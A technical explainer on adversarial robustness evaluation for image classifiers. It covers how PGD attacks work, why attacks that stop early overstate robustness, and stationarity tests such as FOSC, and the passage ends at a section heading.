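# Convergence of adversarial attacks: how unfinished optimisation overstates a model's robustness

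## How an attack measures robustness, and why stopping early flatters the model

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed, within stated limits, so that a machine-learning model gives a wrong or forbidden output. In the usual illustration, pixel changes too small for a person to notice make an image classifier label a cat as a truck. Researchers call a model robust if it keeps giving the right output under such changes. They usually measure robustness with an attack, a program that searches for a harmful change to each test input, and count the inputs for which it finds none.

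The robustness an attack measures depends on how well it searches for harmful changes. If it stops too soon or starts from too few places, it misses some of them, and the model looks more robust than it is. An attack has converged when more searching would no longer change its result. Unconverged and badly chosen attacks have both been a problem in the field. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) re-tested more than 50 published models with a stronger, standardised set of attacks. All but one had lower accuracy than originally reported.

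### Scores, margins and budgets

A classifier takes an input $x$ and returns one score for each class. Its prediction is the class with the highest score. Write $z_j$ for the score of class $j$ and $y$ for the true class. The margin is the highest wrong-class score minus the true-class score:

$$m(x) = \max_{j \neq y} z_j - z_y$$

Suppose a classifier gives a picture of a cat scores of 4.0 for cat, 2.5 for dog and 1.0 for truck. The margin is 2.5 − 4.0 = −1.5, and the classifier is correct. If a change to the picture moves the scores to 3.0, 3.2 and 1.0, the margin becomes 3.2 − 3.0 = +0.2, and the classifier labels the picture as a dog. For any model, a margin above zero means misclassification.

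Many attacks work on a different quantity, the cross-entropy loss, which most classifiers also minimise in training:

$$\mathrm{CE}(x) = -z_y + \log \sum_j e^{z_j}$$

Cross-entropy equals minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the true class. In the cat example it rises from 0.24 to 0.86. No single value of cross-entropy separates right predictions from wrong ones. Below $\log 2 \approx 0.69$ the true class holds more than half the probability, so the prediction is right. With ten classes, only a value above $\log 10 \approx 2.30$ guarantees a mistake, and in between the outcome depends on how the rest of the probability is spread among the other classes. The attack loss is whichever quantity the attack tries to raise, but the margin determines whether the attack has succeeded.

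The attacker adds a perturbation $\delta$ to the input, and the perturbation budget $\epsilon$ caps its size. A norm measures that size by turning the list of pixel changes into one number. The $L_\infty$ norm takes the largest change to any single pixel value, so a budget of 8/255 lets the attacker shift every value at once by up to 8 on a brightness scale from 0 to 255. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) describes this as the most common setting for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour images in ten classes. The budget has to be small enough that the right answer stays the same. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) point out in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that a budget of 0.5 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1 lets an attacker turn any image plain grey, so no classifier can beat guessing.

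### Projected gradient descent

The standard attack is projected gradient descent, or PGD. It improves one perturbation step by step:

$$\delta^{(k+1)} = \Pi_\epsilon\Big(\delta^{(k)} + \alpha \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_\delta\, L(f(x+\delta^{(k)}),\, y)\big)\Big)$$

Here $f$ is the model, $L$ the attack loss and $k$ the step number. The gradient $\nabla_\delta L$ gives the rate at which the loss rises as each pixel value increases. The sign function keeps only the sign of each rate, and the step size $\alpha$ sets how far each value moves. The projection $\Pi_\epsilon$ then maps the result to the nearest allowed perturbation. For the $L_\infty$ norm, this means clipping each change to between $-\epsilon$ and $+\epsilon$. Implementations also clip the pixels to the valid brightness range.

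Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, used a budget of 8 brightness levels and steps of 2 on CIFAR-10. If a pixel value starts unchanged and its gradient stays positive, the first four steps take it to 2, 4, 6 and then 8 levels above its original value. A fifth step would take it to 10, and the projection returns it to 8. The loss goes up, so the "descent" in the method's name refers to the negative of the loss.

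Each step takes one forward and one backward pass through the model, and the run ends at the evaluator's chosen step limit. The number of steps needed varies greatly between images. In *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent*, Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025) report a median of three steps for an undefended model trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Some images, they note, take thousands, and nobody can tell beforehand whether the attack will succeed on a given image.

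### Why the error runs one way

The true robust accuracy of a model on a test set is the share of inputs on which no allowed perturbation succeeds. For $N$ inputs,

$$\mathrm{RA} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} m(x_i+\delta) \le 0\Big]$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. An input that the model gets wrong without any attack counts as a failure, since "no change" is an allowed perturbation. The difficulty is the maximum. It runs over every point of a space with thousands of dimensions, and computing it exactly is NP-hard even for single-layer networks, as *RobustBlack* (2024) notes. In practice this means that no known method does it quickly in general.

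An attack replaces the maximum with the best perturbation it happened to find, $\hat\delta_i$. Since that perturbation is one of the allowed ones,

$$m(x_i+\hat\delta_i) \;\le\; \max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} m(x_i+\delta)$$

If the left side is above zero, so is the right side, and the input is not robust. If the left side is zero or below, the right side may still be above zero. The attack can therefore miss inputs that are not robust, but it never wrongly flags a robust one, so the accuracy it reports is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy. This requires only that the evaluator check that each successful perturbation respects the budget and that the model really errs on it.

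Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) point out in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* that the average loss on held-out data is an unbiased estimate of the expected loss, whereas the loss measured under an attack is biased downwards. They call the gap between the true and the measured loss the model's "obscurity" to that attack. A larger test set reduces the sampling error but not this gap.

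The gap can be measured for small networks. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, wrote the whole network as an optimisation problem in which a 0-or-1 variable records whether each unit is on or off. Given enough time, a solver returns either an adversarial example or a proof that none exists. They applied this method to four networks of the same design, each trained for a different budget, on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The results below are converted from error rates to robust accuracies.

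| Budget $\epsilon$ | Robust accuracy under PGD | Exact robust accuracy | Overstatement (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 95.89% | 95.62% | 0.27 |
| 0.2 | 90.46% | 89.32% | 1.14 |
| 0.3 | 77.30% | 74.21% | 3.09 |
| 0.4 | 60.78% | 51.02% | 9.76 |

The first row is no cause for concern. In the last row, the network misclassified 26.13% of the digits without any attack. An attacker could make it misclassify about another 23%, and PGD missed roughly two fifths of those. *Certified Training* (2022) made a similar comparison using the worst-case loss. Attack-based values were always lower than the exact ones, but stronger attacks generally came closer.

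For most models, robust accuracy can't be computed exactly, but certificates can provide a lower bound to complement the attack's upper bound. A certificate is a proof that no allowed change succeeds on a given input, so robust accuracy is at least the certified share of inputs. The two bounds may be far apart. *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (2026) reports an extreme case for a text classifier built on the sequence model Mamba, where the attacker may swap words for synonyms. The certificates covered 0% of the documents and the attacks left accuracy at about 50%, so the true figure could lie anywhere between.

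### Two nested searches

Evaluators rarely rely on a single run of PGD. They repeat it from new random starting points (restarts), target particular wrong classes, change the loss or other settings, or try a different attack. The reported figure therefore depends on two nested searches. The inner loop is the series of iterations that raise the attack loss for one input in one run. The outer loop searches over runs and keeps the worst result for the model on each input.

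Let run $r$ on input $i$ visit the perturbations $\delta_{i,r}^{(0)}, \dots, \delta_{i,r}^{(K_r)}$, and let there be $R$ runs. Then

$$\hat m_i = \max_{r=1,\dots,R}\;\; \max_{k=0,\dots,K_r}\; m\big(x_i + \delta_{i,r}^{(k)}\big), \qquad \widehat{\mathrm{RA}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\big[\hat m_i \le 0\big]$$

Each run may maximise a different loss, but every run is scored by the margin. The inner maximum is taken over every point on the path because the last point of a run need not be its best. In *Indicators of Attack Failure*, Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021) found that the PGD code in the four most-used attack libraries returned the last point, and so could discard adversarial examples it had already reached.

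If the evaluator keeps the earlier results, more steps or more runs can only raise $\hat m_i$ or leave it unchanged. Measured robust accuracy can therefore only stay the same or fall towards the true value as either loop continues. Stationarity tests, which check whether any small allowed move would still raise the loss, apply to the inner loop, and ensembles of different attacks apply to the outer one.

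An attack can converge within a run and still need more restarts. Gowal, Uesato and colleagues (2019), in *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing*, give a toy example with a single input number and three classes. Moving the input to the left eventually makes the model wrong. Moving it to the right also raises the margin, but the margin is still below zero at the edge of the allowed range. A run that starts on the right converges to that edge without succeeding, and extra steps would not help. With random starts, one run succeeds half the time, and at least one of two runs succeeds 75% of the time.

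On a real network both loops matter at once. Mądry and colleagues attacked one MNIST network, at a budget of 0.3, with four combinations of steps and runs:

| Steps per run | Runs | Total steps per image | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1 | 40 | 93.2% |
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 91.8% |
| 40 | 20 | 800 | 90.4% |
| 100 | 20 | 2,000 | 89.3% |

The network is the same in every row, so the 3.9-point difference comes from the attack alone. The group published its MNIST model as a challenge to other attackers, and Gowal and colleagues lowered its accuracy under attack below the 2,000-step result, to 88.21%, using ordinary PGD with a tuned optimiser, step size and loss.

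### Five images, three runs

How the evaluator combines the runs can matter as much as the runs themselves. In this example, which uses invented numbers, an evaluator runs an attack three times on five images that the model classifies correctly. Each entry is the best margin a run reached on an image.

| Image | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Worst result kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −2.1 | −1.8 | −2.0 | −1.8 |
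| B | **+0.4** | −0.3 | −0.2 | **+0.4** |
| C | −0.6 | **+0.2** | −0.5 | **+0.2** |
| D | −0.1 | −0.4 | **+0.3** | **+0.3** |
| E | −1.2 | −0.9 | −1.1 | −0.9 |
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% | 80% | 40% |

Each run breaks a different image, so each gives an accuracy of 80% on its own, as does averaging the runs or reporting the strongest one. But a real attacker needs only one success per image, and the runs together break three of the five images, so the accuracy to report is 40%. Stopping run 3 a little earlier, with image D still at −0.05, would have raised it to 60%. The true accuracy is 20% if image E has an adversarial example that all three runs missed.

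Carlini and colleagues prefer this per-example reporting to a separate figure for each attack because it is strictly more useful. They say the strongest single attack often comes very close to the per-example figure, so the table shows a larger gap than usual. The gap is wide only when different runs break different images.

Some papers instead report the attack success rate, the share of inputs on which the attack reaches its goal. In the table it is 60%, which equals 100% minus the robust accuracy because the model classified all five images correctly before the attack. This subtraction may not hold when the model misclassifies some clean images. For a model with 90% clean accuracy and 45% robust accuracy, if the evaluator counts only images that were classified correctly before the attack, the success rate is 50% rather than 55%.

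### The same words in adversarial training

"Inner" and "outer" have an older use in this field, and it invites confusion. Adversarial training makes a model more robust by training it on attacked inputs. Mądry and colleagues wrote it as

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} L(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y)\Big]$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights and $\mathbb{E}$ for the average over the data. They call the maximum over perturbations the inner maximisation and the minimum over weights the outer minimisation. The inner part is the same problem as in an evaluation, but the outer part belongs to the model's developer, who is adjusting the model to bring the loss down. In an evaluation the weights stay fixed. The outer loop belongs to the evaluator, and it is a second maximisation.

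An unfinished inner search does more harm in evaluation than in training. Mądry and colleagues saw no benefit in restarting PGD several times per batch during training, because the next pass over the data draws a fresh starting point for every image. An evaluation makes only one pass, so the starting points it omits are never made up for later.

### Fixing the budget or finding the distance

Everything so far has fixed the budget and asked how much damage fits inside it. The alternative is to look for the smallest change that succeeds. Liang, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness*, set the two problems side by side as the max-loss form and the min-radius form:

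$$\max_{\delta}\; L(f(x+\delta),y)\ \ \text{subject to}\ \ \|\delta\|\le\epsilon \qquad\qquad \min_{\delta}\; \|\delta\|\ \ \text{subject to}\ \ m(x+\delta)\ge 0$$

PGD fits the fixed-budget form well, since projecting onto the allowed set is easy for the common norms. The minimum-distance form is harder to solve because its constraint involves the network, but it gives more information about each image. Carlini and colleagues observe that an evaluator who has a distance for every image can sort the distances and read off the accuracy at any budget, whereas a naive fixed-budget attack has to be rerun for each budget. If the distances for five images are 3, 5, 9, 12 and 20 brightness levels, robust accuracy is 80% at a budget of 4 and 60% at a budget of 8.

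Here too, an unfinished search overstates the model's robustness. The distance it returns is an upper bound on the true minimum, so the nearest adversarial example looks further away than it is. *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* (Carlini, Katz and colleagues, 2017) compared a strong iterative attack with proven minima on a very small MNIST network. Under the $L_\infty$ norm, in the cases where the proof finished, the true minimum was on average nearly 12% smaller than the distance the attack had found, and in many instances it was 30% or 40% smaller. The attack had settled in a local minimum. A small first step towards the true nearest example corrected this, but small random first steps did not help much, so restarts cannot be relied on to fix every such failure.

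Such an error changes the reported accuracy only when the budget falls between the true distance and the distance the search found. If the nearest adversarial example is 7 levels away and the search returns one at 9, the evaluator wrongly counts the image as robust at a budget of 8, but the error has no effect at 4 or 12. Fixed-budget attacks also tend to fail when the nearest adversarial example is just inside the budget. When Tjeng and colleagues sorted vulnerable images by their exact distance, PGD from a single random start did very well on the close ones, but its success rate dropped sharply as the distance approached $\epsilon$. Their intuition is that an adversarial example near the edge of the allowed set leaves little room for harmful inputs, so gradient ascent reaches one from fewer starting points. They add that this suggests a network could be made to look robust to PGD without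 being robust, by training it to have as many adversarial examples as possible at distances close to $\epsilon$.

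## When a single attack run has converged

If PGD has used all its steps on an image and the classifier is still correct, either the image has no adversarial example within the perturbation budget or the run ended before reaching one. Knowing whether the run had converged helps distinguish these cases, but "converged" has four meanings in this field. It can mean that the loss has stopped changing, that the run has reached a stationary point, that it has found the global maximum of the loss, or that the model misclassifies the input. A run can meet any of these conditions without meeting the next.

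### Flat loss, stationary point, global maximum, misclassification

The loss can stop changing while its gradient is still nonzero. Suppose an attack changes one pixel by $\delta$, starting from 0 and moving in steps of 2 brightness levels, and the loss is $-(\delta-3)^2$. The first step takes $\delta$ to 2, and after that it alternates between 4 and 2. The loss is −1 at both points, so its curve is flat from the first step onwards. But the gradient is +2 at $\delta=2$ and −2 at $\delta=4$, and a shorter step would reach the peak at 3. PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, so its steps do not shrink near a peak. *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (2025) points out that the resulting step size can prevent convergence even on convex problems, which are the easy ones in optimisation.

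At a stationary point, no small allowed move raises the loss in proportion to the size of the move. The loss there may be far below its maximum. Liang and colleagues give a one-line example that amounts to maximising $\max(\delta, 0)^2$ for $\delta$ between −1 and 1. At $\delta = 0$ the gradient and the loss are both zero, while the maximum, at $\delta = 1$, is 1. A gradient attack that starts at or below zero never moves.

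A run can also find the global maximum of its loss and leave the prediction correct. This usually means the image is robust, but it may not be if the loss is cross-entropy. Suppose that one allowed perturbation gives the true class a probability of 0.40 and two wrong classes 0.30 each, and that another gives them 0.45, 0.54 and 0.01. Cross-entropy is 0.92 at the first perturbation, where the prediction is correct, and 0.80 at the second, where it is wrong. If nothing else in the allowed set has a higher loss, a perfect maximiser of cross-entropy ends at the first perturbation and misses the second. A perfect maximiser of the margin would find a misclassification, because the margin is above zero exactly where the prediction is wrong.

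Misclassification requires none of the other three. If PGD crosses the decision boundary on its second step, the attack has succeeded on that image, however the loss would have changed later. Tests of convergence therefore matter for the images that the model still classifies correctly.

### From the Frank-Wolfe gap to FOSC

Without constraints, we can test for stationarity by checking whether the length of the gradient is close to zero. This test fails under a perturbation budget because the run may have to stop at the edge of the allowed set while the loss is still rising, so the gradient there is not close to zero. Lacoste-Julien (2016), in *Convergence Rate of Frank-Wolfe for Non-Convex Objectives*, uses the Frank-Wolfe gap, which takes the constraint into account. Chen, Yi and Gu adopted it for attacks in *A Frank-Wolfe Framework for Efficient and Effective Adversarial Attacks* (2018).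 Wang, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training*, then used it to judge individual adversarial examples, calling it the first-order stationary condition (FOSC).

Let $g$ be the gradient of the attack loss at the current perturbation $\delta$. FOSC is

$$c(\delta) = \max_{\|\delta'\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \langle \delta' - \delta,\; g \rangle$$

The angle brackets denote the inner product, which multiplies matching entries of two lists and adds the results. Since $g$ holds the rate at which the loss rises with each pixel value, $\langle \delta'-\delta, g\rangle$ is a straight-line estimate of how much the loss rises in moving from $\delta$ to $\delta'$. FOSC is the largest such estimate over all $\delta'$ in the allowed set. It can't be negative, because choosing $\delta'=\delta$ gives zero, and for a smooth loss it equals zero exactly when $\delta$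 is a stationary point.

The maximum in this formula needs no search. The current perturbation is fixed, so its part can move outside:

$$c(\delta) = \max_{\|\delta'\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \langle \delta', g \rangle \;-\; \langle \delta, g \rangle$$

Under an $L_\infty$ budget, each entry of $\delta'$ can take any value between $-\epsilon$ and $+\epsilon$ independently of the others. The best choice is $+\epsilon$ where the gradient is positive and $-\epsilon$ where it is negative. Either way, the entry contributes $\epsilon|g_i|$, and the absolute values of the gradient's entries add up to its $L_1$ norm. Hence

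$$c(\delta) = \epsilon\,\|g\|_1 - \langle \delta, g \rangle = \sum_i \big(\epsilon |g_i| - \delta_i g_i\big)$$

PGD already computes $g$ at every step, so tracking FOSC adds almost no computation. For an $L_2$ budget, which limits the straight-line length of the perturbation, the same argument gives $\epsilon\|g\|_2 - \langle\delta,g\rangle$.

Because no term in the sum can be negative, FOSC is zero only if every pixel value either has a zero gradient or has moved as far as the budget allows in the direction that raises the loss. Wang and colleagues list two cases, one where the gradient is zero everywhere and one where every value of the perturbation is at its limit. The conditions in *On Neural Network approximation of ideal adversarial attack* (2023) apply to each pixel value separately, so they also cover a mixture of the two.

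### Two pixels, worked through

Suppose the budget is 0.1 and, for simplicity, the gradient is (3, −1) at both perturbations below. The loss rises when the first pixel gets brighter and when the second gets darker. The $L_1$ norm of the gradient is 4, so the first part of the formula is 0.4.

| Perturbation | Inner product with gradient | FOSC | Share from pixel 1 | Share from pixel 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
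| (0.1, 0.05) | 0.3 − 0.05 = 0.25 | 0.4 − 0.25 = 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 |
| (0.1, −0.1) | 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4 | 0.4 − 0.4 = 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the first row, the second pixel is on the wrong side. Moving it from 0.05 to −0.1 changes it by 0.15, which at a rate of 1 accounts for the whole gap. In the second row, both pixels are at their best limits. The gradient's length is $\sqrt{10} \approx 3.16$ in both rows, so it can't be used to distinguish the finished run from the unfinished one.

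The 0.15 is a forecast, and the true gain may be larger or smaller if the loss curves. Lacoste-Julien shows that if the loss is concave (bends downwards in every direction) over a convex region containing the current point, the best value in that region is guaranteed to exceed the current one by no more than the gap. But a neural network's loss generally isn't concave across the whole allowed set.

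### Keeping pixels between 0 and 1

Wang and colleagues define the allowed set by the budget alone, but a real image also has to keep its brightness values between 0 and 1. Liang and colleagues show that the two limits combine into one interval for each pixel value $x_i$:

$$l_i = \max(-\epsilon, -x_i) \;\le\; \delta_i \;\le\; u_i = \min(\epsilon, 1-x_i)$$

Repeating the derivation with these limits gives

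$$c(\delta) = \sum_{g_i > 0} g_i\,(u_i - \delta_i) \;+\; \sum_{g_i < 0} |g_i|\,(\delta_i - l_i)$$

Each pixel value now contributes the size of its gradient times the distance it can still move in the direction that helps the attack. If the first pixel in the example has a brightness of 0.95, it can rise by only 0.05. The best allowed perturbation is then (0.05, −0.1), where the new formula gives zero. The old formula gives 0.4 − 0.25 = 0.15, which suggests the run is unfinished even though no allowed move would help. The error could be large on MNIST, where most of each image is pure black. A black pixel that would have to get darker to help the attack adds $\epsilon|g_i|$ to the old formula and nothing to the new one.

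### What FOSC showed on CIFAR-10

Wang and colleagues trained an eight-layer network on CIFAR-10 using ten-step PGD with a budget of 8/255 and a step size of 2/255. They attacked the test images in the same way and sorted the results into 20 groups by FOSC, from 0.0 to 0.1. As FOSC approached zero, accuracy fell and average loss rose roughly linearly. They also tracked 20 randomly chosen images during the attack. FOSC fell steadily towards zero, while the loss levelled off at very different values across images. An evaluator therefore can't tell whether a loss of 1.5 is high for a given image, but the target for FOSC is zero for every image.

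In a second experiment, the group trained models with 20 PGD steps per image and varied the step size from the whole budget down to an eighth of it. Steps of a half or a quarter of the budget gave the most robust models. In the last pass over the training data, the FOSC values for these settings clustered more closely around zero, but the loss distributions were almost the same for every setting. Varying the number of steps from 10 to 40, with a step size of a sixth of the budget, hardly changed robustness or FOSC.

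So FOSC detected a difference in attack quality that the loss did not. This is good evidence for using FOSC to monitor training, but weaker evidence for using it in evaluation, because the group measured these models' robustness with PGD attacks from the same range of settings. If all of those attacks had missed the same adversarial examples, the comparison would not have shown it.

Wang and colleagues also used FOSC to decide when to stop attacking an image during training. The attack stops once the image's FOSC falls below a threshold, which drops from 0.5 to zero as training goes on. *DAC-LoRA* (2025) applies the same closed form to vision-language models, which process images and text together.

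### High and low readings

A high FOSC can indicate a failed attack that is not apparent from the accuracy figure. In *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, Li, Liang and colleagues (2024) studied TRADES, an adversarial training method that penalises differences between a model's outputs on clean and attacked inputs. They trained models on CIFAR-100, a 100-class image dataset, with identical settings but different random seeds. A regular run had an accuracy of 24.4% under ten-step PGD and 20.3% under AutoAttack, the standardised set of attacks from Croce and Hein. An unstable run had 28.7% and 10.4% respectively. The unstable model therefore looked more robust under PGD, although it was about half as robust as the regular one when measured with AutoAttack.

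During unstable training, FOSC changed sharply within a single pass over the data, while accuracy under PGD moved only slightly. Li and colleagues plotted the loss around the attacked images and found it very rugged, which made local gradients a poor guide for the attack. They attribute the false robustness to gradient masking, in which adversarial examples exist but the model's gradients don't help an attacker find them. Seven of ten runs at their default settings showed this problem.

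They read a smaller FOSC as a sign of less gradient masking. That fits a rugged loss but not a flat one, because FOSC is built from the gradient and is zero wherever the gradient vanishes, whatever the perturbation. In the example $\max(\delta,0)^2$, every starting point from −1 to 0 has a FOSC of zero and a loss of zero. A classifier that is extremely confident in the true class can have much the same effect, because the gradient of cross-entropy shrinks as that confidence grows. An evaluator who sees FOSC near zero therefore needs to check the size of the gradient too. If the gradient is large and the pixel values are at their limits, the run has made all the progress it can from its starting point. If the gradient is tiny, the attack may have made no progress at all.

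FOSC also depends on the scale of the loss. Multiplying the loss by ten multiplies FOSC by ten, though the perturbation and the prediction stay the same. Wang and colleagues correctly describe the measure as affine invariant, but that property concerns the input space. As Lacoste-Julien explains, stretching or shifting the input space does not change the gap. Switching from a brightness scale of 0 to 1 to one of 0 to 255, for example, makes the budget 255 times larger and the gradients 255 times smaller, so the two changes cancel out. Because FOSC does vary with the loss, a threshold of 0.1 from one model may not indicate the same degree of convergence on another, or even on the same model at another point in training. Under the same attack, the models of Wang and colleagues had much lower FOSC values early in training than later.

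Dividing FOSC by $\epsilon\|g\|_1$ removes the scale and gives a ratio between 0 and 2. In the two-pixel example, the unfinished run has a ratio of 0.15/0.4 = 0.375. The ratio becomes unreliable when the gradient is close to zero, because the numerator and denominator are then both tiny.

### Kinks in the loss

The theory behind the gap assumes a smooth loss, which many networks don't have because they use rectified linear units, or ReLUs. A ReLU passes on a positive input unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero, which puts a kink in the network's output where the unit's input crosses zero. If the maximum is on a kink, FOSC may never approach zero. For example, the loss $-|\delta|$ with a budget of 0.1 peaks at $\delta = 0$, but at $\delta = 0.001$ its gradient is still −1 and FOSC is 0.1 + 0.001 = 0.101. The loss can rise by only 0.001 from there, but the gain estimated from FOSC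 is about a hundred times larger.

Smoothing the kinks first does not automatically fix this. Silveti-Falls, Molinari and Woodstock (2026), in *Frank-Wolfe with Moreau Envelope Smoothing for Nonsmooth Nonconvex Problems*, note that a small gap on the smoothed problem need not imply much about the original. They prove bounds that link the two when the objective is the sum of a smooth part and a simpler non-smooth part, but a deep ReLU network does not split up in this way.

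*Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods* (2020) corrected PGD for three causes of failure, including kinks and a loss of zero, and tested it on networks trained to be provably robust. The corrections changed measured accuracy by 0.58 to 1.61 points. Kinks were the main cause of failure on MNIST, and zero loss was the main cause on CIFAR-10. In one case the corrections brought the accuracy to within 0.46 points of a proven lower bound.

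### A solver with stopping tolerances

Liang and colleagues' attack, PWCF, uses a general-purpose solver for constrained problems that can handle functions with kinks. With every solution, it returns an estimate of how close the solution is to stationarity and the amount by which it violates the constraints. The solver stops when both numbers are below a tolerance, which the group set at 0.01. If it reaches its iteration limit first, the evaluator can see from the two numbers how far it was from finishing, which attacks that stop after a fixed number of steps don't indicate.

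The stationarity estimate handles kinks by combining gradients from several recent steps. If some weighted average of them is close to zero, this suggests a stationary point nearby. For the loss $-|\delta|$, steps on either side of the peak have gradients of +1 and −1, which average to zero. To choose the tolerance, the group ran the solver well past an estimate of 0.01 on an example image, and the objective improved only marginally.

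PGD needs no violation tolerance because it projects onto the allowed set, but PWCF may end slightly outside the budget. PWCF combines the excesses of all the pixel values into a single $L_2$ norm, so a tolerance of 0.01 would let one value overshoot by 0.01 if the others stayed within bounds. That overshoot is a third of the 0.03 budget the group used on CIFAR-10. The evaluator therefore has to clip the result to the allowed set and check the prediction again.

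PWCF has a good stopping rule, but its strength still depended on the loss it used. On a CIFAR-10 model with a clean accuracy of 90.81%, PWCF with the margin loss reduced accuracy to 68.20%. Auto-PGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, reached 67.71% with the same loss. With cross-entropy, PWCF reduced accuracy only to 88.71%, compared with 69.44% for Auto-PGD. Liang and colleagues think this is probably because the gradient of cross-entropy grows during the attack and makes it hard for the solver to satisfy the constraints. PWCF can also take about ten times as long as Auto-PGD on fixed-budget problems, so they recommend it for evaluation rather than training.

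PWCF caps the margin at 0.01, a value at which the attack has already succeeded. The loss is flat above the cap, so a successful run passes the stationarity test automatically. This is harmless, since an evaluator needs the test only for runs that failed.

### Local and global maxima

Neither FOSC nor the PWCF estimate can distinguish a poor local maximum from the best one. Both examine the slope near the current point, which is the same at a low maximum as at a high one and can also be zero at a minimum. *Optimization over Trained Neural Networks* (2025) notes that the surface of a ReLU network consists of flat, tilted pieces and may contain local maxima, local minima and saddle points.

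Wang and colleagues' proof that training converges does not settle whether a converged attack has found the global maximum. It assumes that the loss is strongly concave over the whole allowed set, so there is only one maximum and any stationary point is the global one. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (2018) describes an MNIST "eight" for which PGD with 200 steps and ten restarts found no adversarial example, but an exact solver found an allowed perturbation that made the network classify it as a "two".

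Liang and colleagues mention that Mądry's group found the loss surface to be mostly benign, with gradient methods often ending at values close to the global maximum. Marro and Lombardi (2023), in *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*, checked this kind of claim directly on small MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks. They compared the exact distance from each image to the decision boundary with the best result from a pool of seven attacks. On average, this best result overestimated the distance by only 2.04% to 4.65%. Because these figures use the best of seven attacks, they don't show how close a single run would come.

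Finding the global maximum exactly is infeasible for large networks. Among inputs that turn the same ReLUs on and off, the network is a linear function, so maximising a margin is easy. But 200 units have up to $2^{200}$ on-off patterns, or about $10^{60}$, which is too many to check. Marro and Lombardi prove that even deciding whether an $L_\infty$ adversarial example exists for a ReLU classifier is NP-hard. They show that such a network can compute any formula of true-or-false variables, so attacking it can mean finding values that make the formula true.

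Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025), in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, show that even approximating the maximum of a ReLU network to within any fixed factor is NP-hard. They also show that going through the linear regions one by one is essentially the best general method, assuming a standard conjecture about the difficulty of such logic problems. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (2018) proves that estimating distances in the $L_1$ norm, even to within a factor of about the logarithm of the number of units, is infeasible in general unless P = NP.

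These are worst-case results about networks built to be difficult. A trained classifier may be much easier to attack, as the small networks of Marro and Lombardi evidently were. But a full-size image classifier usually has no exact answer to compare with, so the only practical way to find out whether a run stopped at a poor local maximum is to start another run from a different point.

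## Step sizes, iteration limits and early stopping

A second run is worthwhile only if each run can move far enough to find an adversarial example. Under an $L_\infty$ budget, one PGD step changes a pixel value by at most the step size $\alpha$, so $K$ steps change it by at most $K\alpha$. Each pixel value may differ from its clean value by $-\epsilon$ to $+\epsilon$, so a run from the clean image must move it by $\epsilon$ to reach either end of that range, and a run from a random start may have to move it by up to $2\epsilon$.

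### How far the steps can reach

Suppose the budget is 8 brightness levels and the evaluator uses ten steps of 0.5. Starting from the clean image, no pixel value can change by more than 5 levels, so the evaluator has in effect tested a budget of 5, whatever budget the paper states. Ten steps of 1 level can reach the limit of 8 from the clean image. But if a random start puts a pixel value 8 levels below its clean value and the best change is 8 levels above, those ten steps only take it to 2 above. Ten steps of 2 levels cover 20, which is enough from any start if the gradient keeps its sign.

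*Robust Feature Inference* (2023) mentions two common step sizes. One is a quarter of the budget $\epsilon$, which several works on RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust image classifiers, have used. The other is $2\epsilon$ divided by the number of steps. With a budget of 8 levels and 40 steps, the first gives steps of 2 levels and a total travel of 80. The second gives steps of 0.4 and a total of 16, exactly the width of the allowed range, so a pixel value that has to cross the whole range falls short if its gradient changes sign even once.

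A test on tabular data shows the effect of steps that are too short. In *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, Rajhans and Khawarev (2026) attacked a small neural network that detects intrusions from network traffic records. They tried budgets from 0 to 0.30 standard deviations of each feature. Their Robustness Index is the accuracy under attack averaged over these budgets, so a lower value means a stronger attack. They compared ten-step PGD with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes a single step as large as the budget.

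| Attack | Step size | Most it can move a feature | Robustness Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 10 steps | 0.005 | 0.05 | 0.776 |
| PGD, 10 steps | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.761 |
| PGD, 10 steps | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.724 |
| FGSM, 1 step | the budget | the budget | 0.713 |
| PGD, 10 steps | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.679 |
| PGD, 10 steps | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.674 |

PGD was weaker than FGSM at the three smallest step sizes, which are also the three too small for PGD to get from the clean input to the edge of the largest budget. Rajhans and Khawarev attribute this to the scaling of the data and to clipping at small budgets, but their explanation relies on ten steps of 0.01 adding up to 0.30, when they add up to 0.10. The limited distance PGD could move is enough to explain the pattern.

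### Circling the maximum

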